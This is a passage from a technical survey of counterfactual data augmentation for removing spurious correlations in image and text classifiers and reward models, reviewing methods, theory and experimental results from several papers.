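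The proposed remedy is to sample the context from P(Z | X), or to cover all the likely contexts. In the numerical example, a third of the edits of x = 1 would then use z = 1 and produce −1, which supplies the missing link. For reviews, the researcher could tell annotators to read some positive ones as sarcastic, but this requires a rough idea of how common sarcasm is.

### Generators trained on confounded data

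A program that learns to edit from data has a related weakness, because it also learns the data's correlations. If nearly all the sevens in a collection are red, a generator trained on it will tend to produce red sevens. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows an existing method for making young faces look old that put dark patches on some women's chins, because beards are correlated with age among the men in the data.

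Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, point out that stronger confounding makes counterfactuals harder to generate. The generator has to learn from the few examples that break the correlation. For example, if 95% of 6,000 sevens are red and the rest are split evenly among nine other colours, each of those colours appears on only about 33 sevens.

A follow-up, *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023), measures the confounding between two features, such as digit and colour. The measure compares what one feature reveals about the other when we merely observe it and when we set it. In their causal graph, where the features share causes but do not influence each other, it equals twice the mutual information:

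CNF(Z₀; Z₁) = 2 × I(Z₀; Z₁)

With ten digits and ten colours, the measure can range from 0 to 2 ln 10, or about 4.6. In the coloured-digit data, it was 0.07 when the data-generating program forced a fixed colour on each digit 10% of the time, and 4.04 when it did so 95% of the time.

Setting either feature at random brings the measure to zero, so only one needs to be set. Reddy and colleagues set the causal feature. Their generator changes the digit and keeps the colours, so this is a label-flipping edit. They train the generator only on the part of the data in which the features are unrelated, to keep it from learning the confounding.

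They tested this on three sets of digits and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In the digit sets, each digit was paired with one colour, two colours or two textures in 95% of the training images. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, which was more common among the women. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test images without these correlations. "Reweighting" here means repeating the unconfounded images until they are as numerous as the original data.

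| Training | One colour | Two colours | Textures | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.8 | 50.1 | 41.8 | 91.2 |
| Unconfounded images only | 64.9 | 48.9 | 44.0 | 83.0 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 | 57.4 | 45.5 | 92.6 |
| CutMix (pasting patches between images) | 43.7 | 32.0 | 16.6 | 91.1 |
| CycleGAN, changing the spurious features | 68.8 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 90.5 |
| Conditional GAN, changing the causal feature | 61.3 | 41.0 | 17.5 | 90.8 |
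| Diffusion model, changing the causal feature | 80.3 | 73.8 | 62.7 | 94.7 |

CutMix did badly on the digits, as one would expect, because each pasted patch keeps its combination of shape and colour. The diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, was the only generator that beat reweighting. The conditional GAN, an older type of generator, made the same kind of edit but did worse than ordinary training on all four tasks, so the quality of the generator mattered a great deal. The comparison used one generator to change the causal feature and another to change the spurious ones, so it is unclear which kind of change is better.

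The digits had a second spurious feature, stroke thickness. In training, 0 to 4 were thin and 5 to 9 were thick, while the test set mixed the two. As the paper describes it, this rule had no exceptions, so even the "unconfounded" images contained no thick 3s. A generator trained on them could not learn what a thick 3 looks like, and its images probably repeated the pattern.

If there are enough unconfounded images, a generator may not be needed. In a second CelebA experiment, the task was to recognise smiling, which was correlated with gender, and the training set had at least 3,000 images of each combination of the two. Training on the unconfounded images alone gave 88.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the diffusion model and 80.9% for ordinary training.

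The 2022 paper instead adds two penalties to the generator's training. One applies when an edit fails to change the intended feature, and the other when it also alters the feature that should stay the same. On digits with two colours, this raised accuracy from 43.3% to 92.4%. The ordinary classifiers in the two papers scored differently on the same kind of data, so the papers' results are not directly comparable.

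### Ties between answers

Editing a causal feature can also change spurious features. Srivastava and colleagues give this as a reason for adding tied pairs when training reward models. When a language model rewrites an answer to make it clearer, the answer may also become longer. A reward model trained on the pair, with the clearer answer marked as better, can learn to reward length.

Under the unrelated question of a tied pair, the clearer answer is no better than the other but is still longer, so the tie discourages the model from rewarding length. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the training error for a tie is

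−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) is the probability the model gives to the first answer being better. The error is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

A reward model trained on ties under unrelated questions could learn to ignore length only when an answer is off topic, and still reward it when the answer is relevant. Even so, leaving out the ties made the results worse. On reWordBench, which rewords or reformats answers without changing their meaning, the full method reached 72.7% accuracy with the Gemma-2-9B model, compared with 64.7% for an earlier augmentation method and 60.0% for ordinary training. On new data from the training source, the three methods scored within about a point of each other. The full method uses both the rewritten answers and the ties, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the ties.

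### Checking edited examples

An experimenter cannot compare an edit with the true counterfactual, which nobody has seen, but can test for several kinds of error.

The first check is whether the label is still correct. People who have not seen the intended label can label a random sample of the edits. If 10 of 200 are wrong, the error rate is about 5%, give or take 3 points. This check is worth doing because, in studies of label-flipping edits, the share that had the intended label ranged from about half to over four fifths. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Fryer and colleagues that used automatic measures to score rewritten texts on fluency, presence of the intended attribute, and preservation of the label and meaning. An automatic judge costs less than human labelers, but if it was trained on the same confounded data, it may accept edits in which only the spurious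 feature matches the intended label.

To check whether an edit changed other attributes, one can train a separate predictor for each and compare its outputs before and after the edit. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) did this for chest X-rays. Under standard classifier-free guidance, which makes a generator follow its instructions more strongly, changing the medical finding also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex. The paper's method, which controls groups of attributes separately, reduced these shifts. The predictors need balanced training data, or they may misclassify a change in the finding as a change in sex.

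Some attributes should change, however, because the edited attribute causes them. A face made forty years older should also have greyer hair. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) tests medical images for both requirements, using a separately trained predictor to read the attributes from the edited image. A generator that followed the causal graph was best or close to best in all cases, but it did worse when the researchers reversed arrows in the graph. The check therefore depends on knowing which attributes cause which.

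Reber and colleagues devised a check that needs no list of attributes. They have a language model make an edit and then reverse it. If the language model changes only the intended attribute, a reward model should give the twice-edited texts the same scores as the originals. When they tested edits to the sentiment of chatbot answers, the scores shifted, so the rewriting had changed something besides sentiment.

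To see how much this matters, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only whether each review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review scored −7.6 originally, −5.6 after the first rewrite, and −5.6 after the second, which restored the initial vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. Across the data set, the error from comparing originals with single rewrites grew with the number of typos, while the error from comparing the two rewrites stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

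The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions. Correcting typos meets this condition, but the problem Srivastava and colleagues worry about does not. If making an answer clearer lengthens it and making it less clear shortens it again, the twice-edited answer matches the original, and the check detects no problem. The check also misses any change that doesn't affect the reward model's score. Predictors for particular attributes, such as a simple word count, are therefore still necessary.

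A last check is to train a classifier to tell edited examples from originals, as Kaushik and colleagues did with BERT. If it succeeds, a model trained on the same data may also detect the edits and keep using the spurious feature in unedited texts, which are the only kind it will classify in use. A possible remedy, based on Reber and colleagues' double rewrite, is to replace the originals with twice-edited versions, so that both halves of the training data show the same traces of the editor. They used the double rewrite only to measure reward models and did not test it for training, and training on rewritten text alone could create a new mismatch with the natural text the model will classify.

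## What must be known before augmenting

All of these checks assume that the experimenter knows which features an edit should change and which it should leave alone. Training data alone cannot supply that knowledge. Suppose the animal's outline and the colour of the ground each match the label in 90% of a collection's photographs, and one feature's mismatches are unrelated to the other's. Exchanging the two features would leave every count the same, so no calculation from those counts could show that colour is the spurious one. More photographs taken under the same conditions would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. People can tell the two features apart because they already know that a cow on sand is still a cow.

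### Two processes behind the same data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem remains when one feature predicts the label better than the other. In its example, as in the pooled Colored MNIST training data, shape matches the label in 75% of images and colour in 85%. Two processes could have produced these data. In the first, shape determines the label, apart from random flips, and the label determines the colour. In the second, colour determines the label and the label determines the shape. The table gives the percentage of images in which each feature matches the label.

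| Process | Feature | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape determines the label | Shape | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| | Colour | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| Colour determines the label | Shape | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| | Colour | 85 | 85 | 85 |

Under either process, both features match the label in 63.75% of the pooled images, only colour matches in 21.25%, only shape in 11.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An engineer who has only the pooled images might randomise colour, which leaves a classifier that uses shape. Suppose the spurious feature later matches the label 10% of the time, as in the Colored MNIST test domain. The classifier is then 75% accurate if the first process produced the data and 10% accurate if the second did.

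Lin and colleagues built the second data set, MCOLOR, and tried several training methods on both. EIIL infers the domains from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained model and then looks for features that are stable across them. LfF gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. The table gives percentage accuracy in the test domain.

| Method | Domain labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
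|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| LfF | No | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |

None of the methods without domain labels did well on both data sets. EIIL works if the feature that ordinary training prefers is the spurious one. Ordinary training prefers colour in both, but colour is spurious only in the first.

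They prove that, in general, for any pooled distribution of this kind, another process produces the same distribution but has different stable features, including at least one that was spurious in the original. Choosing between the processes therefore requires an assumption or further information.

Domain labels can help identify the spurious feature, because they show which feature matches the label at a constant rate across domains. They help only if the spurious feature's match rate varies between the training domains. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both domains, it would have looked as stable as shape. When domain labels are unavailable, Lin and colleagues use an additional variable, such as the time or place of each recording, and learn to divide the data by it so that unstable features show up as clearly as possible.

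An engineer who augments a dataset by shifting the hue of every image and keeping its label assumes that colour doesn't matter to the label. Training then proceeds as if that were true.

### What the augmentation varies becomes style

This is easiest to see in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from images without any labels. The usual method makes two altered versions of each image and trains the network to represent them alike. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, analyse what such a network learns. They suppose that an invertible function produces each image from two groups of variables, content c and style s, and that the augmentation changes only style. The content may influence the style, as when a camel makes a sandy background more likely. If x̃ is an altered version of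 the image x, the network g minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is the average squared difference between the two representations. The entropy, H, measures how widely the representations are spread and stops the network from giving every image the same representation. They prove that, with unlimited data and under some technical conditions, including that every style variable has a chance of changing, the network keeps all of the content and none of the style.

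In the theorem, content means whatever the augmentation leaves unchanged, so the engineer, not the theorem, decides which features to treat as causal and which as spurious when choosing the augmentation. A network trained with colour shifts will treat colour as style even if its eventual task is to pick out ripe tomatoes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular care in fields such as medical imaging.

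They tested this on computer-generated pictures of seven objects, including a teapot, a hare and a cow, under coloured lights. They trained each network without labels, then measured how well its representation predicted the object's class and the background hue. For hue, a score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

| Change between the two versions | Accuracy on object class | Prediction of background hue |
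|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 42% | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 14% | 1.00 |
| Both | 100% | 0.02 |
| Hues changed before rendering | 100% | 0.00 |

With only small crops, the network kept the background colour but lost the object, classifying it with 14% accuracy, no better than guessing among seven classes. Two crops of the same picture share a background colour even when one misses the object, so the network could match them by colour alone. Adding colour distortion removed this shortcut.

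The first and last rows compare altering the finished image with intervening on the scene. Both removed the hue, but only the intervention reliably preserved the class. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that colour distortion introduces colour combinations that the rendering program could never produce, which gives the network other things to encode. So although the distortion changes the intended feature, it fails the equivariance condition.

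### When the list is incomplete

When an augmentation covers only some of the spurious features, a model can rely more on the others, so even strong noise may do little to reduce its overall reliance on spurious features. Suppose a regression predicts a confounder C, which has variance 1, from two features that each equal C plus independent noise of variance 0.25. An engineer who knows about only the first feature adds noise to it during training.

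| Noise added in training | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Variance 1, on the first | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Unlimited, on the first | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If neither feature has a true effect, adding noise of variance 1 reduces the excess error under intervention only from 0.89 to 0.81. With ten such features, the total weight would be 0.98, and removing nine of them would still leave a weight of 0.80. If only the second feature's link to C breaks after training, the augmented model does worse than the original because it relies more on that feature.

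*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tested for this effect in image classifiers. It introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of pictures that each show a car, a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Classifiers must tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the second object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both are misleading in only 0.25% of pictures.

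The table shows how accuracy changes, in percentage points, when one or both cues are misleading. The CF+F augmentation alters the shortcut cues, and CutMix pastes patches from one image into another. Group DRO uses shortcut labels and minimises the error of the worst-performing group.

| Training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
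| CF+F | −16.0 | +0.4 | −19.4 |
| CutMix | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Group DRO, background labels | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

CF+F removed the reliance on the object and increased the background gap by 0.7 points. That increase is weak evidence of harm, especially as the loss when both cues mislead fell by 50 points. CutMix and group DRO are much clearer examples of a model replacing one shortcut with another. With background labels, group DRO reduced the background gap by 11 points and increased the object gap by 16.

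The same paper reports a shortcut that was already present in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Many of the training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and an ordinary network's accuracy on cartons rises by 30 points when the researchers add a watermark to the test pictures. With augmentations that change texture or background, the rise was 36 points. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the extra 6 points amount to three pictures. Across all classes, either augmentation barely changed the loss of accuracy caused by the watermark.

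Last Layer Ensemble, Li and colleagues' method, trains a separate final layer for each augmentation and another classifier that sets how much weight each layer gets. It reduced every gap in UrbanCars, but it needs one augmentation for each type of shortcut, so somebody must know the types beforehand.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains when covering one shortcut makes a model worse. It treats each feature as a vote on the label, weighted according to how often the feature is right. Suppose the odds of being right are 9 to 1 for shape, 19 to 1 for background and 4 to 1 for a second object, and that their errors are independent. A logistic regression model trained on unlimited data multiplies the odds of the features that favour the true label and divides by the odds of those that oppose it. The model is correct if the result exceeds 1.

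| Misleading features | No augmentation | Object randomised | Background randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 9 × 4 / 19 = 1.9 | 9 / 19 = 0.47 | 9 × 4 = 36 |
| Object | 9 × 19 / 4 = 43 | 9 × 19 = 171 | 9 / 4 = 2.3 |
| Both | 9 / (19 × 4) = 0.12 | 9 / 19 = 0.47 | 9 / 4 = 2.3 |

Randomising the object makes the model fail on pictures where only the background is misleading, because the object had helped to outweigh the background. Randomising the background instead makes the model right in every case, even though it still uses the object.

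Alavi proves that both patterns hold generally in this model. The accuracy of the worst group never falls as the engineer covers more shortcuts, but individual groups can get worse. An incomplete list is enough if the odds for shape exceed the product of the odds for all the uncovered shortcuts. Covering only the strongest shortcuts may therefore be enough, but engineers cannot verify this without knowing how strong the unlisted ones are.

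The same thing happened with real photographs. Alavi pasted birds onto scenes of land or water and added a watermark. The background matched the kind of bird 95% of the time, and the watermark matched it 90% of the time. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised the worst group's accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomising both shortcuts raised the worst group's accuracy to 98.2%.

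The benefit did not extend to shortcuts that the augmentation did not change. In another experiment, the task was to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial shortcuts. Covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42 points on pictures where only some of the other four were misleading. Engineers may not notice such a loss because the usual evaluations confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out.

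### Selecting augmentations with a domain classifier

Ilse and colleagues reduce what the engineer has to know. If the data come from several labelled domains, a program can estimate which augmentations hide the differences between them:

1. Divide the data from the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each candidate augmentation, train a classifier on augmented images to recognise the domain, and record its accuracy on the validation set.
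3. Choose the augmentation with the lowest domain accuracy, averaged over five runs, together with any others within its standard error.

An augmentation that randomises the features h_d should weaken the arrow from the domain d to h_d, making the domain harder to predict from the image. The ten candidate augmentations were rotation, shifting, scaling, shearing, vertical and horizontal flips, and changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

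They tested the algorithm on Colored MNIST and two other datasets. Rotated MNIST has digits rotated by 0°, 30°, 60° or 90°, with different digit frequencies at each angle. PACS has four domains, each a different style of picture, and seven classes, including dogs and guitars. For Rotated MNIST and PACS, they used each domain in turn as the test domain. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent.

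| Data | Augmentations selected | Ordinary training | Selected augmentations | All ten at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | Rotation | 85.7 | 95.9 | 70.5 |
| Colored MNIST | Hue, shifting | 17.1 | 74.1 | 65.4 |
| PACS | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue | 67.1 | 74.9 | 58.8 |

On Colored MNIST, the result is close to the 75% that a perfect shape classifier would score. Invariant risk minimisation reached 66.9%, although its settings had been tuned on the test domain. On PACS, accuracy on photographs hardly changed, and most of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.1% to 72.2%. The sketches are black lines on white, so a network that relied on colour had little information to use.

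These results show that the selected augmentations work, but the evidence that the algorithm can find them is uneven. The evidence is good for Rotated MNIST, where the domain classifier's accuracy was 65% with rotation and between 89% and 99% with the other candidates. The algorithm could also choose the range of angles. When the training domains were 30°, 60° and 90°, domain accuracy fell steadily from 92.6% with rotations of up to 15° either way to 51.7% with rotations through the full circle.

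On Colored MNIST, a domain classifier has almost no way to tell the two training domains apart. They differ only in how often colour and label disagree, and the classifier does not receive the label. That leaves the agreement between colour and shape, which is 65% in one domain and 70% in the other, so even the best possible classifier would be right only 52.5% of the time. Measured domain accuracy was between 50.0% and 50.4% with every augmentation. Hue and shifting beat rotation by about two thousandths of a percentage point, so hue may have been selected by luck.

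The margins were also small on PACS. Domain accuracy was at least 96% with every candidate, so none of them hid the style of the pictures. Rotation, which greatly lowers accuracy on PACS when used alone, scored only 0.13 points above the last augmentation selected.

The algorithm also depends on three kinds of prior knowledge.

Each image must have a domain label, and the spurious feature must differ between domains. If every hospital in a collection used the same misleading tag, hiding which hospital an image came from would not stop the model from relying on the tag.

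Someone must also supply the candidates, because the algorithm can only rank what is on its list.

The third requirement is that the domains differ only in spurious features. If Swiss cows had longer coats than Egyptian ones, a classifier could use the coats to recognise the country, and the algorithm would favour augmentations that blur them. A similar problem arises if some labels are more common in one domain than in another, because the causal features then help to predict the domain. Turning every image black would give the lowest possible accuracy at predicting the domain. Ilse and colleagues avoided this by choosing augmentation ranges that would not destroy all the information in an image, which again required human judgement about what matters.

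### Many augmentations or a few

On all three collections, applying all ten augmentations at once was worse than applying only the selected ones, and on two it was also worse than ordinary training. This seems to contradict Akbar and colleagues' advice, drawn from their linear theorem, to use outcome-invariant augmentations generously.

Some of the ten alterations were not outcome-invariant. Rotation, for example, can turn a 6 into a 9. The settings were also strong, with brightness multiplied by any factor from 0 to 2 and contrast by any factor from 0 to 11. A brightness factor of 0 makes the picture entirely black, and a contrast factor of 0 makes it entirely grey. Combining alterations can also destroy a shape that survives each one separately.

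Rotating the animals in PACS lowered accuracy, which is harder to explain in this way. A horse turned upside down is still a horse, and Akbar and colleagues use rotated cats and dogs as an example of outcome invariance. Ilse and colleagues argue that animals and people usually stand upright, that networks use this, and that "label-preserving" is therefore too weak a description of a good augmentation. An augmentation can keep the label correct while removing evidence for it. Uprightness is such evidence, and it was just as available in the test pictures as in the training pictures, so removing it brought no benefit.

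The two groups also measure success differently. Akbar and colleagues want to recover the true function f, so they place no value on a cue that f ignores. Ilse and colleagues measure accuracy in a new domain, where any cue that remains stable is useful. The linear theorem also assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent f exactly. A network trained on a few thousand pictures has to learn to recognize horses at every angle, and it may do this less well than it would have learned to recognize only upright ones.

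The generous approach is therefore reasonable when the engineer is confident that each alteration does not change the outcome, when the altered features will not be useful evidence later, and when there are enough data to learn the task despite the extra variation. With nonlinear models, the alterations must also not increase the bias on unaltered inputs. The optical device comes closest to meeting these requirements, and using all the augmentations together on it worked as well as using the best single one.

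If suitable domain labels exist, selecting augmentations is safer than using all of them when some might damage causal features or when data are scarce. The choice also depends on how bad the known shortcut is. On Colored MNIST, using all ten augmentations scored 9 points lower than using the selected two, but 48 points higher than ordinary training.

Mistakes about causal features are particularly harmful when the list of spurious features is incomplete. In Alavi's bird pictures, the researcher replaced the bird with one of the other kind in 5% of the edited images and kept the old label. When the edits randomised only the background, these swaps lowered the worst group's accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. They made the bird's shape a less reliable predictor of the label, while the watermark still predicted it as well as before.

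## Finding spurious features from the data or the model

Lin and colleagues proved that no procedure can find spurious features from pooled data alone. Several research groups have built methods that do not require anyone to identify these features beforehand, but the methods still need a list of candidate attributes, a teacher who can recognise the true class, or an assumption about how spurious features behave.

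### Estimating the effect of each attribute

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, start from a list of attributes that may or may not be spurious, such as the race of a tweet's author when the task is to predict sentiment. The training data must record each attribute. For each one, they estimate its effect on a yes-or-no label y:

TE = P(y = 1 | do(a = 1)) − P(y = 1 | do(a = 0))

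A spurious attribute has an effect of zero. During training, the method edits the inputs to change an attribute and penalises the squared difference between the resulting change in the model's output and the attribute's estimated effect. If the estimated effect is 0.2 and the output changes by 0.5, the penalty is (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09.

If people assigned the labels by reading the inputs, an engineer can calculate a feature's effect on the label by editing the inputs and predicting how people would label the edited versions. The engineer can also calculate it if the data record every attribute that causes the label. Kumar and colleagues give no guarantee if unrecorded attributes also cause the label, or if the label causes the input, as when a patient's illness affects what a doctor writes in a clinical note.

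The table gives their estimates from one of two estimators as the spurious correlation rises from none (50%) to almost complete (99%). The true effect is zero in the first three rows and presumably in the fourth.

| Data and spurious attribute | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences, confounder recorded | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Synthetic sentences, confounder hidden | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
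| Digits, rotation | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Tweets, author's race | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The estimates are worst when the attribute and the label are strongly correlated, which is also when the method is most needed. With a 99% correlation, hardly any examples show what happens to the label when the attribute takes its unusual value.

Kumar and colleagues prove that rough estimates can be enough for a linear classifier with one causal and one spurious feature. If the causal feature has the larger estimated effect, a strong enough penalty selects the classifier that ignores the spurious feature. However, the penalty in the proof divides each feature's weight by that feature's estimated effect. The general version of the penalty pulls the model towards the estimate itself, so an estimate of 0.37 for race would encourage some reliance on race.

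In the experiments, changing the spurious attribute generally affected their classifier's output less than the outputs of competing methods, and accuracy was similar to or better than with ordinary training. One competing method sorts attributes into spurious and causal, then trains on edited copies. It found no spurious attributes in the digits. It identified race as spurious in the tweets, but the resulting classifier relied on race more than one trained the ordinary way.

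The method produces no estimate or penalty for an attribute missing from the list. It also needs edited inputs, which GPT-3 generated for the tweets, so errors in these counterfactuals can affect its results.

### Asking a teacher about the classifier's shortcuts

An engineer who cannot list the attributes can instead examine which changes to an image alter the classifier's answer. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, do this with counterfactual knowledge distillation. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.) The procedure has four steps:

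1. A generator changes an image just enough to flip the classifier's answer.
2. A teacher compares the two images and judges whether the true class has changed.
3. If it has not, the altered image joins the training data with its old label.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise blond hair from photographs in which most blond people are women. When the generator edits a picture to change the classifier's prediction of "blond", it may turn a blond woman into a blond man. The teacher still labels the hair blond, so the new picture keeps that label. The edit changes gender without anyone having to name it as a spurious feature.

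The researchers tested the method on five data sets. The spurious features were the brightness of the background behind a small square, a copyright tag on pictures of smiling people, the sex of blond people, the hospital that supplied a tissue sample, and the size of follicles from rat ovaries. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the combinations of class and spurious feature. RR-ClArC penalises a network for responding to a known artefact, and DFR retrains the network's last layer on balanced groups.

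| Method | Squares | Smiling | Blond hair | Tumours | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Random changes by a diffusion model | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| DFR | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 79.2 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

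The last three competitors received perfect labels for the spurious feature, which makes the method's lead on four data sets impressive. But the teacher in most of these experiments was another classifier, trained on data without the spurious correlation. An engineer who had such data could use that classifier instead. The table therefore shows how the method performs with a very good teacher. On the squares, a human teacher also improved the classifier, while a teacher who answered at random reduced its accuracy to chance.

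Unlike reweighting, the method still works when the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious pattern, because the generator can create them. The method therefore depends heavily on the generator. Accuracy on the tumour images rose from 55.3% to 78.7% with the researchers' own generator, SCE, but stayed the same or fell with three older ones.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared several correction methods on small data sets with very strong correlations and found this method the most consistently effective. Methods that needed group labels performed worse when an automatic tool supplied the labels, because the tool handled very small groups poorly. Both also worked on the original method, so their result is not an independent confirmation.

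### Faster generators

SCE takes almost a minute to produce one image. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) introduced DiDAE, a generator that produced up to 64 images per second. It uses a pretrained vision model to represent an image as a list of numbers, moves those numbers along one direction, such as the one for hair colour, and turns the result back into an image. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) improved DiDAE. The table gives images per second and the gain, the percentage of the original classifier's average group error that the correction removes.

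| Generator | Squares: speed | Squares: gain | Blond hair: speed | Blond hair: gain | Tumours: speed | Tumours: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCE | 0.02 | 90.6 | 0.02 | 23.4 | 0.02 | 22.2 |
| FastDiME | 2.4 | 66.3 | 1.5 | 13.1 | 0.43 | 15.3 |
| DiDAE | 47.8 | 77.0 | 14.3 | 35.5 | 0.35 | 35.0 |

DiDAE did worse than SCE on the squares and better on blond hair. Its lead on tumours is uncertain, since the gain varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE ran only once.

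The teacher can also judge each direction once instead of every image. On the squares this worked as well as judging images individually (a gain of 80.1 compared with 79.2), but on blond hair the gain fell from 32.7 to 20.9. The directions for blond hair came from photographs with labelled attributes, so the method again relied partly on a list of attributes. For the squares, directions found without labels worked almost as well.

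DiDAE can also search for shortcuts. Bender, Kunz and colleagues tested a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions that other researchers had extracted from a vision model. They ranked the directions by how many edited images flipped the classifier's answer. Rail tracks came second and graffiti third. Graffiti was a known shortcut, but nobody had reported the tracks. The classifier labelled pictures of empty track as freight cars.

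The first author acted as teacher and marked the tracks as spurious. One round of correction then raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The test set had only 45 pictures with tracks, and the original classifier got two of them wrong, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Discovering the shortcut matters more than the improvement, because it shows that a teacher can recognise a shortcut nobody had listed beforehand. The discovery still required a dictionary that contained the relevant direction and a person who knew that tracks are not part of a freight car.

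A teacher can fail by mistaking a spurious feature for the one that defines the class. For example, the number of inner cell layers determines whether a follicle is growing, but growing follicles are also usually larger. A teacher who believed that size defined the class would judge that an enlarged follicle had changed class. The algorithm would then discard the image, and the classifier would keep using size.

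### Using models to mark words

Some methods for text use a model instead of a teacher to select the important words. *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (Plyler, Green and Chi, 2022) trains a selector to pick 10% of a review's words and a classifier to predict the label from those words alone. A language model then rewrites the selected words to fit the opposite label. The other words stay the same, as they do when people edit a text to flip its label. If the label rates a beer's smell, "smells great, tastes terrific" should become "smells awful, tastes terrific".

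A selector that has learned to use taste will choose the wrong words. The edit then gives "smells great, tastes awful" a negative label for smell, which weakens the causal feature. Suppose that this happens at random in a share α of reviews, that both labels are equally common, and that the causal and spurious features match the label with probabilities p₁ and p₂. In the originals and copies together, these probabilities become

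causal: α/2 + (1 − α)p₁  
spurious: (1 − α)/2 + αp₂

If both features start at 75% and α is 20%, the causal feature falls to 70% and the spurious one to 55%. Plyler and colleagues count the edits as beneficial if the spurious feature loses more information about the label than the causal one. When the two start equally informative, this requires the selector to be wrong less than half the time.

They conclude that a selector can make more mistakes and still meet their criterion when the spurious feature is the stronger one, but edits that meet the criterion can increase that feature's relative advantage. If p₁ is 75%, p₂ is 85% and α is 60%, the edits meet the criterion because the spurious feature loses more information than the causal one. But the causal feature now matches the label 60% of the time and the spurious one 71%, so the spurious feature carries more than four times as much information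 as the causal one, up from about twice as much. A strong spurious feature also makes selector errors more likely.

The researchers tested the method on hotel and beer reviews. The table shows the percentage of selected words that people had also marked as relevant. "Same label" means the language model rewrote the words without changing the label, which controls for the effect of extra data.

| Reviews | Originals only | Same label | Flipped label |
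|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel location | 26.1 | 31.4 | 39.8 |
| Beer appearance, ratings correlated | 56.3 | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Beer smell, ratings correlated | 45.4 | 41.7 | 61.8 |
| Beer palate, ratings correlated | 35.0 | 32.4 | 41.2 |
| Beer appearance, correlation reduced | 86.9 | 82.0 | 82.8 |
| Beer smell, correlation reduced | 79.7 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| Beer palate, correlation reduced | 46.4 | 66.0 | 67.8 |

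Flipping the label gave the best result in six of the seven cases. In the seventh, the selector already did well, so errors could do more harm. Several averages varied by more than 10 points between runs. Accuracy on reviews from the same source did not consistently rise, and there was no test on another source.

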